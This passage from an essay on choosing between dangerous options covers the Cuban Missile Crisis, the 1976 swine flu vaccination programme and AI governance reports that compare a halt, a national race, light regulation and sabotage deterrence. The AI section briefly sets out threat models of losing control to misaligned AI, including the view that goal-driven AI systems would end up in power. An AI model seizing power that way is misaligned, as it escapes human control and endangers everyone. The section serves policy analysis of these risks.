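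This raises the estimated danger of an invasion most, because American troops would have landed within range of nuclear weapons that their commanders did not expect. The air strike also looks much more dangerous if McNamara was right that it would probably lead to an invasion. To use invented figures, if a strike had a 70% chance of leading to an invasion, and the defenders then had a 30% chance of using a tactical weapon, the strike would have a 21% chance of leading to nuclear use by that route alone. Missiles that survived the strike could also have been launched. Twenty-four launchers were ready on 27 October, so destroying two-thirds would have left eight, and there were warheads in Cuba for their missiles.

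The tactical weapons add little to the risk of the blockade, because it put no troops ashore, but they make doing nothing somewhat worse. The settlement of 28 October did not cover the tactical warheads, because the Americans did not know about them. In November the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan proposed training the Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons, then decided that leaving nuclear arms with such an independent ally was too risky. The last tactical warheads did not leave Cuba until 1 December.

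### The danger inside the blockade

Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Kennedy and his advisers discussed how the Navy would use practice depth charges to signal the submarines to surface, but they did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

On the night of 27 October, the submarine B-59 surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft. The National Security Archive (2022) published the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. He described searchlights, planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, and more than 300 shells fired from automatic cannons. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not understand what was happening.

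Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a fuller account in 2012. Savitsky thought war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

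Ketov was not on B-59, and the crew members who support his version did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov spoke only of what a captain might have done in that position and left out his own role. A near-launch is plausible, but how close it came is unknown. *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, describing one man overruling two others on a submarine, which goes further than these accounts do.

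The episode makes the blockade look more dangerous than its supporters believed. It doesn't make the blockade worse than the alternatives, because the submarines would also have been near Cuba during an air strike or an invasion, when their captains would have had much better reason to think that war had begun. But it does suggest a safer way to run a blockade. The blockade was meant to stop ships carrying weapons, and forcing submarines to the surface did little to help. The Navy needed to know where the submarines were, since they could have attacked its ships, but following them might have been enough.

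### The missing option

McCone's list did not include a trade, although the United States had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union, that it could offer to remove. An early planning memorandum, reprinted by the publisher Macmillan, mentions offering to withdraw them at a summit. Kennedy raised the subject on 18 October, and two days later McNamara said that the Soviets would remove their missiles only if they got something in return. But Kennedy wanted to leave any offer until later. An open trade made under pressure would have looked as though the United States was giving up an ally's protection to save itself.

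On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Later that day Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and the American military pressed Kennedy to let its planes return fire.

That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports Kennedy as saying that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey. But the president needed four or five months, Kennedy said, and could say nothing in public because an announcement would tear NATO apart. He added that only two or three other people in Washington knew.

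The American record differs from Dobrynin's version. Kennedy (1962) wrote in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* that there could be "no quid pro quo". He also wrote that the matter could be settled satisfactorily in four or five months, but someone crossed that sentence out by hand. The deletion makes Dobrynin's version more believable, as does his report in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding three days later but refused to put it in writing.

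Trading away the American missiles in Turkey had been a bad option, but keeping the trade secret made it a good one. The missiles were obsolete and Kennedy already wanted them gone, so most of the danger lay in allies finding out why he was removing them. The weapons on each side had not changed since that morning, but Kennedy had found a way around a political obstacle, which Konoe had failed to do in 1941.

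The offer's effect on Khrushchev is harder to judge. Soviet ships carrying missile equipment had turned back on 25 October, when his government was already deciding to withdraw the strategic missiles, so the offer may only have made the retreat easier. Nye thinks it probably mattered more than people believed at the time. Kennedy also had another alternative to force. Blanton reports that, according to Rusk, Kennedy was willing to propose a public trade through the United Nations if the crisis went on much longer.

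The secrecy misled the public, which believed for years that Khrushchev had simply given way to American firmness. Blanton asks whether the officials who planned the Vietnam War would have trusted calibrated threats less if they had known how this crisis really ended.

### Judgement or luck

Rusk and colleagues credit the settlement to Kennedy and Khrushchev, and especially praise Kennedy's continuous control of American actions. McNamara, who signed their statement, later said "We lucked out". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) quotes him describing both leaders as "lucky as well as wise". Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had favoured an air strike, called his own account *Homage to Plain Dumb Luck*.

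Kennedy's judgement helped avoid the strike and the invasion. He rejected both as first moves without knowing about the tactical weapons, and he held back again on 27 October after the Soviets shot down the U-2. His reasons were good even given what he knew. McNamara had warned that a strike could lead to an invasion and then to an uncontrolled war, and that argument did not depend on whether the Soviets had tactical weapons in Cuba.

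Luck played a larger part in keeping the blockade from going wrong. On the same day as the B-59 incident, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and the Soviets might have taken it for the start of an attack. The National Security Archive reports that American fighters over Alaska were carrying nuclear weapons. Kennedy had not chosen any of this, and he could not have planned on Arkhipov's calm, though that too was a matter of judgement.

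Hellman estimates that a crisis like this one has more than a 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war. His estimate is based on his reading of the incidents, so it is not much more reliable than the participants' own figures. If he is roughly right, Kennedy may have chosen the least bad course and still run a risk that few people would knowingly accept. Rusk and colleagues thought the two governments could and should have avoided the crisis. They wrote that Khrushchev would probably never have sent the missiles if the United States had explained its position on Soviet nuclear weapons in the Americas earlier and more clearly.

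## The American swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the American government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never came. President Ford's advisers had only 13 confirmed cases of illness and a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, whereas Kennedy's advisers in 1962 had photographs of the missiles they feared. Ford's advisers believed they had two weeks to choose between vaccinating everyone and leaving the country exposed.

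### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, held about 19,000 people in January 1976. According to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006), about a third of them were new recruits. Many men reported respiratory illnesses that month, and one who refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases, found that he and three others had caught swine flu, a virus that had infected almost only pigs since the late 1920s.

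*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is the fullest account of what followed. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, wrote it at the request of the next administration's health secretary. By March, blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus from one another. Investigators searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and foreign countries, but found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else.

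Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and leading experts thought such a change always led to a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent flu specialist, had just warned in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, but he based this on only three pandemics. A longer historical review found gaps of 10 to 49 years.

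The case for expecting another 1918 was much weaker. The virus had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, and antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims. No laboratory test could show how deadly a flu virus was. One of the 13 people known to have fallen ill had died, but with 500 people infected, that was a death rate of only 0.2%.

### From a possibility to a deadline

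The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while Kilbourne thought one very likely. They kept these estimates to themselves because they regarded them as personal judgement rather than science. They told Neustadt and Fineberg the estimates only later, when hindsight may have lowered the numbers.

The decision whether to make a swine flu vaccine was urgent. Drug companies grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the supply for the coming winter. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that farmers would normally slaughter the roosters at this point, and the companies could then not restart production for several months. But nobody expected to start injecting the vaccine before July.

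David Sencer, the CDC's director, combined the two decisions in a memorandum finished on 13 March. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, gave no probability, and called the situation "go or no go". He offered four options: doing nothing, a limited effort that left much to the market, a programme run entirely by government, and one that also used private doctors. He recommended the last, which aimed to immunise 213 million people in three months for $134 million. None of the options was to make the vaccine and wait to see whether the virus spread.

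Officials stated the warning with more certainty as it moved up the government. David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked an official how likely a pandemic was and was told that the probability was unknown. He took this to mean that it was above zero, which he thought was enough to justify acting because no politician could later defend having ignored it. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. A White House (1976) memorandum of 23 March called the strain particularly virulent and likely to kill people who caught it, which was untrue even at Fort Dix.

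Mathews had merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If each had a 20% chance, the chance of both was 4%.

The White House briefing paper for Ford's meeting on 22 March repeated the two-week deadline for manufacturers. His aides warned him that he could not win politically, because voters would blame him for needless sore arms if no pandemic came and for doing too little if one did. One aide described the memorandum as "a gun to our head", because someone would leak it if Ford refused. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

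Two days later Ford sought advice from a group of outside experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. They all raised their hands in favour of going ahead. Ford asked for objections, heard none, and offered to listen to doubts in private, but nobody came. Several of those present thought he had already decided, and one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress to fund enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

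Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's advisers, later explained the reasoning with a table of four outcomes. In the table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme, so vaccinating everyone was never worse than having no programme. But this assumed that a programme would do no harm if no pandemic came, and most of the advisers privately expected that there would be no pandemic.

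### Making the vaccine and holding it

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, had proposed a third option at the March meeting. He wanted companies to make the vaccine but thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million people. According to a reporter who was there, he asked at what point in the spread of the disease and in their preparations they would stop and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. In April he wrote to Sencer that there would still be time for caution if no significant outbreak had occurred by September. Britain took a similar approach, with a small stockpile and a programme for people at high risk.

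Sencer's staff objected that a vaccinated person needed two weeks to become immune, while flu made people ill within days and could spread by plane. In June the CDC argued that a vaccination campaign would take two to three months, while a pandemic virus could be widespread in less than two months.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of waiting. Suppose vaccination began with the first new outbreak and continued at an even pace for ten weeks, while the virus took eight weeks to become widespread. By then only people vaccinated in the first six weeks would be immune, leaving 40% of the target population exposed.

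The true figure might have been worse. In the programme's busiest reported week, doctors and clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people, and six weeks at that rate would have covered fewer than 40 million. But there was no visible disease to frighten people into queueing. One sceptical state health commissioner said he could have vaccinated everyone reachable in his state within six weeks. Sabin, who by June had come to favour waiting, wanted to train volunteers who could cover a whole area in a day or two, but nobody tested his claim or the commissioner's.

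Whether waiting was worth the risk depended on the chance of a pandemic. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. Suppose, purely for illustration, that holding back the vaccine in a similar pandemic would have caused 10,000 extra deaths. The later estimate of the vaccine's risk, one death per two million people, implies about 100 deaths if 200 million people had received it. Vaccinating early would then have saved lives on average only if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%. The experts' private odds in March were above that threshold, but the answer could change if those odds fell.

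Alexander's proposal would have given the government time to see whether they did. Waiting until September also carried less risk than waiting through the winter, although the deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic had begun in August. The mass programme vaccinated nobody before October anyway.

### What the programme achieved and cost

The plan began to fail in the summer. Trials in June showed that a single dose either left children unprotected or gave many of them unpleasant reactions, so the programme would have to start without children. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress hesitated to take over the legal risk until an unknown disease struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for a few days swine flu seemed a possible cause. It was a different illness, now known as Legionnaires' disease, but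 Congress still passed a law taking over the risk.

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after vaccination at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found nothing wrong with the vaccine. On an ordinary day, 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died, so in a mass programme some people were bound to die soon after vaccination by coincidence. CDC staff had expected such deaths but had not prepared the public for them.

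Between 1 October and 16 December the programme vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Sencer and Millar put the total at 45 million. In those weeks investigators found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and death. More cases followed. By January the CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times more likely. Its advisers estimated one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations. That implies 200 to 400 extra cases among 40 million vaccinated people, and the estimated risk of death implies about 20 deaths.

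Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December. Officials could not tell people how large the risk was until they had studied it, and there was no swine flu outbreak to justify the risk. Mass vaccination never resumed.

The false alarm did other harm. Congress had provided $135 million for the programme, and a CDC official blamed a rise in measles on the diversion of staff and money. Sencer lost his job. Neustadt and Fineberg worried most about the CDC's reputation, because people might ignore its next warning even if it was right. Any system for detecting rare disasters will sometimes raise a false alarm, so those who run it need a response they can repeat without running out of money, staff or public trust.

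### Two decisions in one

Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer's first mistake was to tie the decision to vaccinate, which could wait, to the urgent decision to manufacture vaccine. Combining the two made the proposal harder to refuse and left everyone from Sencer to Ford only two weeks to think about the largest vaccination campaign in American history.

The second mistake was that nobody said in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Most specialists by then thought the odds of a pandemic were dropping every week, but Cooper replied that one was still possible and its probability still unknown. As Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'", and Ford continued with the programme.

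A number could have fallen. Suppose the chance of a pandemic in March was 10%, and a coming pandemic had an even chance of showing itself somewhere by July. After four months without an outbreak, the probability would be:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%

If a coming pandemic had a 90% chance of appearing by then, the answer would be 1.1%, close to the point where early vaccination stopped saving lives in the earlier example.

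Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to state probabilities, mainly because people who give different numbers then have to explain why. They knew that many doctors would refuse, so they proposed a fuller version of Alexander's question instead. It asked what evidence would change the plan, when, why, and to what. Sencer could, for example, have planned to start vaccination only after a second outbreak of a stated size. They also wanted officials to write down practical assumptions, such as one dose per child, so that a result like the June trial's would force a review.

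Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought only the December one might count as a review. In June the advisers heard Sabin's case for stockpiling the vaccine, but state officials objected that their plans were too far along to change. Stallones, whom Alexander had partly persuaded, found that objection compelling. If the advisers had agreed on a test in March, the states could have planned for either result.

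Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet showed in *The Swine Influenza Decision* (1976) how using numbers could change the plan as well as the timing. Using a 10% chance of an epidemic, they calculated that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit, and that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted. Their paper appeared in September, just before vaccinations began. In an August Gallup poll, only about 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated, and the programme vaccinated roughly a quarter of adults.

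### The later defence

Thirty years later, several participants argued that the decision had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, maintained that he had supported immediate vaccination on the basis of the best science available in an unprecedented situation. Dowdle (2006), who had run the CDC laboratory that identified the virus, recalled in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that in March nothing showed whether a pandemic would follow. These are good reasons for having made the vaccine, but they do not explain why the plan stayed the same after months without another outbreak.

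Sencer and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme at the CDC, went further and wrote that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little, and that the small risk from the vaccine would hardly have mattered if the virus had spread. That is probably true, but the government could have made just as much vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Sencer and Millar conceded that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserved "serious question and debate".

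They are less convincing about how the fear of 1918 took hold. They blamed an official on Mathews's staff and said the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918. Yet Sencer's own memorandum listed as its second fact that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans. They acknowledged that Ford's personal sponsorship had made the programme harder to change or stop.

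## Strategy reports that find danger on every path

Japan's leaders in 1941 and the American presidents after them had days or months to compare their options, and they argued mostly in secret. AI strategists have had longer, and several have published their comparisons. One of the most detailed is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They describe four paths for AI and call three of them reckless and dangerous.

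### Four paths and four dangers

On the preferred path, countries first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They later use it to halt work on the most advanced systems, perhaps for decades. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under light regulation, companies carry on much as they do today. In a sabotage standoff, countries hold AI back by threatening to wreck any rival project that goes too far.

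Barnett and Scher judge each path against four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers over AI, and lock-in. Misuse includes terrorists making a biological weapon with AI's help. Lock-in means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
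| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, not calculated probabilities. They rate loss of control low under a halt because nobody would build superintelligence before learning how to steer it. The monitoring that enforced the halt would also make misuse harder, and countries that had built the off switch together would be less likely to fight over AI. They rate lock-in medium because somebody has to control the switch. MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, describes this risk as "relatively low" if countries build the switch together. The risk is more severe if one country wins a race and then imposes a halt on everyone else.

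The national project does badly because it would rush to build superintelligence, give other powers a reason to attack, and aim to put one country in control. Only the risk of misuse is low, since tight security would keep the models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher list seven things the project would have to get right, including staying ahead, avoiding war, aligning the AI, turning a technical lead into a decisive one, and preventing a power grab at home. If each independently had a 90% chance of going well, all seven would go well only 48% of the time. The real chances are linked, and some failures would not be catastrophic, but a plan with so many necessary steps needs each one to be very reliable. MIRI adds that even an American victory would probably not last, because AI systems with their own goals would end up in power.

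Light regulation does nothing about loss of control. It also makes misuse likely, because companies would probably release very capable models for anyone to download. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to remain much easier to make than to defend against, though some people hope that defensive technology would keep pace. They rate the risks of war and lock-in as medium because the race would be less provocative and more organisations would share the power. They also doubt that this path can last, since governments are unlikely to leave a technology with so much military value in private hands.

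The threat of sabotage slows everyone down, which reduces the risk of losing control of AI, though countries might still build dangerous systems to make money. The threat works only if projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to spy on and damage, and that balance is hard to maintain. The risk of war is high because sabotage may provoke retaliation.

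### What the preference for a halt depends on

On these ratings, no other path does better than the halt on any of the four dangers, so the halt comes out ahead however a reader weighs them. The threat of sabotage likewise equals or beats the national project on every danger. Light regulation is harder to rank against those two, because it has a lower risk of war but a higher risk of misuse.

But the ratings describe a halt that countries have already achieved. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing one as a drawback, separately from the four dangers. A failed attempt, in which one country paused while a rival continued in secret, would need its own row. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to stop, so for now they ask them to build the off switch without committing to use it. They suggest that the United States might pause first and use its lead to negotiate.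 If the lead is small, the United States would have to pause at the same time as China.

They think humanity has one acceptable path if it acts together, but that politics currently blocks it. The outlook is worse for the United States acting alone, because they expect a purely domestic halt to fail eventually as other countries catch up.

There is some historical evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it will be extremely useful before it reaches the point where development must stop, and inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous uses of computer chips from harmless ones.

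The most important assumption behind their ratings is that alignment is hard. They think that alignment may take decades to solve and that systems able to cause a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. They state both views openly but refer readers to other works for most of the argument that misaligned AI would take control.

If alignment turned out to be easy, loss of control would be a low risk on every path, but the national project would still carry high risks of war and lock-in, and light regulation would still carry a high risk of misuse. The halt would still do at least as well as every other path on all four dangers. But its drawbacks, including slower economic and medical progress, would matter much more, because it would no longer be preventing the worst outcome. The claim that the current path will likely lead to extinction depends heavily on alignment being hard, while the claim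 that racing is dangerous depends on it much less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes many of the same dangers but recommends a version of the sabotage path. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper rejects three other strategies.

Leaving AI companies entirely alone would help terrorists and hostile states get dangerous technology. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because no country could check that the others had stopped. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible from space and vulnerable to attack. China would not wait to see whether the Americans dominated it or lost control of their AI.

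Their objection to a moratorium is strong against a voluntary one, but Barnett and Scher want a halt with inspections and enforcement. The two reports differ more over whether countries can agree on verification in time than over whether promises are enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country whether or not the rival can control it. Each country therefore has a reason to disable any rival project that seems close to success, and a country that expects to be sabotaged has less reason to start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. Their wider strategy includes keeping chips and powerful models away from terrorists, and strengthening each country's economy and armed forces.

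They set out a ladder of possible attacks, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
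| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Escalation up this ladder is the most direct route to war. If a country's covert attacks fail and it still believes its survival is at stake, it has a reason to try something stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. But if China and the United States did resort to them, two nuclear powers would be attacking each other's territory.

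Secrecy creates another danger. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so a developer can mistake covert sabotage for a software bug. That protects the attacker, but it also means the sabotage doesn't deter the developer. A government may also mistake a real accident for an attack and retaliate.

Timing may be the most serious problem. Sabotage can stop a project only if:

time to notice + time to act < time the project needs to gain a decisive advantage

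The right-hand side could shrink quickly once AI systems do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, two years of work would take about ten weeks, and a rival that needed three months to notice and respond would be too late. A rival that foresaw this might attack before the fast phase began, when the evidence of danger was weaker and a mistake more likely.

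To make the standoff safer, they propose that governments explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences kept both superpowers vulnerable. Fortification would be difficult anyway. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

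With all these measures in place, the standoff would look much like an international halt. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "joint off-switch" as a way to stabilise it, and Barnett and Scher think that a working system of threats might eventually resemble their own off switch. The threats could help get countries to negotiate, but they could also start a war before they reached an agreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI close to three in a million, the risk Arthur Compton supposedly accepted for the atomic bomb. The story is doubtful, but a limit that strict would exclude far more than obviously reckless plans, since a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. The same limit on nuclear war would probably rule out their own strategy too, because threats between nuclear powers are riskier than that.

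### Would governments really attack?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a government would attack a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might then take risks comparable to those the United States took during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

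The same warning sign can lower the danger on one path and raise it on another. Clear evidence that AI was about to become far more powerful might persuade governments to negotiate, which would reduce the danger of losing control of AI. It might also persuade one of them to attack before its rival pulled ahead. Governments would therefore do better to agree on a response before the evidence arrives.

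Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: losing to the rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. Preventive attacks are only one source of the danger of war. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and would win.

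They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar case in *Against racing to AGI*, so the newer paper is not independent confirmation.

A halt and a standoff both depend on dangerous projects needing large numbers of chips that outsiders can find, and both papers warn that better algorithms may remove that need. One useful warning indicator would be the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If it fell below what inspectors could track, both strategies would become more dangerous. Barnett and Scher leave open exactly when countries should begin a halt.

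### How alignment and timing change the choice

An analysis from December 2024 instead compares three strategies to see which looks best under different assumptions. The first is regulated cooperation, in which national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and use their systems to defend everyone. The second is a bid for advantage, in which the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and tries to win. The third is a global moratorium.

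The columns below give the time until AI can fully replace a person who works remotely, and the rows give the difficulty of alignment.

| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Bid for advantage | Regulated cooperation | Regulated cooperation |
| Moderately hard | Bid for advantage or moratorium | Regulated cooperation with stronger safeguards | Regulated cooperation |
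| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Regulated cooperation |

If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race to build advanced AI, because nobody can control the result. If alignment is easy but time is short, misuse and hostile states become the main worries, and a strong lead looks more attractive. But if advanced AI arrives by 2027, a moratorium may be the best choice even if alignment is fairly easy. If there are decades left, governments can develop rules gradually and researchers can learn more about alignment.

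Barnett and Scher place the world near the bottom left of this table, where a moratorium looks best. Others who favor a halt may do so simply because they share this view of the science. Two strategists could agree on every entry in the table and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

To show the effect of difficulty and timing clearly, the comparison makes two large assumptions: all three strategies are possible, and none starts out much better than the others. In reality, a moratorium is probably the hardest to achieve. A reader who thinks a bid for advantage is likely to cause a war should rate it lower throughout the table.

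The table's recommendation can also change because time passes. Someone who in December 2024 expected such AI in six years, and has not changed the date, now expects it in four. If that person thinks alignment is easy, the recommended strategy has changed from cooperation to a bid for advantage without any new evidence about AI. The sharp boundary at five years exaggerates the change, but some change makes sense because slow strategies become less useful as the date approaches.

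Given this uncertainty, it matters how easily a country can change course. Regulated cooperation is the most flexible, since governments can tighten the rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium. A bid for advantage is harder to abandon because it makes rivals distrustful. Ending a moratorium is risky because developers could make a sudden leap if chips kept improving while AI research stood still.

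### Measures that might help on every path

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) disputes the idea that safety must come at the expense of progress. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. It recommends transparency rules, independent audits, whistleblower protection, and more government testing of AI models. Most of these would cost companies very little. For example, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email a government office every few months.

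They also want rules that governments can update quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of a model that formed the basis of a leading system. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so it is not fully comparable with the bill's threshold, but a fixed limit could still have missed an important model.

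Winter and Bullock allow that AI could become extremely dangerous. They think nobody can yet say whether its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and they accept that strong regulation may become necessary if severe dangers appear. They oppose an international ban on advanced AI mainly because research would probably continue in authoritarian states and because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also see no realistic chance of such a treaty soon.

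Like the 1976 proposal to stockpile the swine flu vaccine, their approach separates an urgent, fairly cheap decision from a much more drastic one. But it needs a trigger, and Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met. It also has to prepare for the right response. An agency that can audit American companies is useful, but it cannot verify a treaty with China. If such a treaty turned out to be necessary, most of the work would still lie ahead.

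Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, agrees that racing is dangerous but thinks there are better ways to seek security. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that a country can't be confident of winning because it can't know how AI will develop or what its rivals have already learned. In 2023, for instance, the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside important American infrastructure for years.

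More certainty could make matters worse, because a country convinced it was losing might take desperate measures, including detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground to destroy its rival's electronics. Drexler would prefer countries to verify limits on one another's weapons without revealing sensitive details, look for arrangements that benefit everyone, and build defences that threaten nobody. They could start by working together on safety standards while still competing elsewhere.

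Drexler considers cooperation less risky than racing, but that does not make it safe. His essay is mainly about conflict between states, so it offers little reassurance about losing control of AI. He also expects AI to improve software security first and to make the large-scale deployment of defences possible last. Countries might build offensive weapons in the years between, and they would have to start cooperating before any of them thought it was about to win or lose.

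Rendall and colleagues propose a more limited form of cooperation that needs no treaty, in which countries share what they learn about alignment. Each has a reason to do so, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could backfire if it made governments confident enough to race faster, but it should reduce the danger from any developer that would continue anyway.

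### When stopping looks worse

wolajacy, who thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, accepts that AI may cause a catastrophe and ranks the options differently. The fear is that once a pause had ended the investment boom, only the steady improvement of computer chips would be left to drive progress.

Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace (2026) had taken almost the opposite position in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk of a stop lasting for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

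A simple example shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose that going ahead carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that pausing before building would cut it to 10%. Let p be the chance that nobody ever resumes, and let v be how bad that would be compared with a catastrophe. Pausing is better if:

p × v + (1 − p) × 10% < 20%

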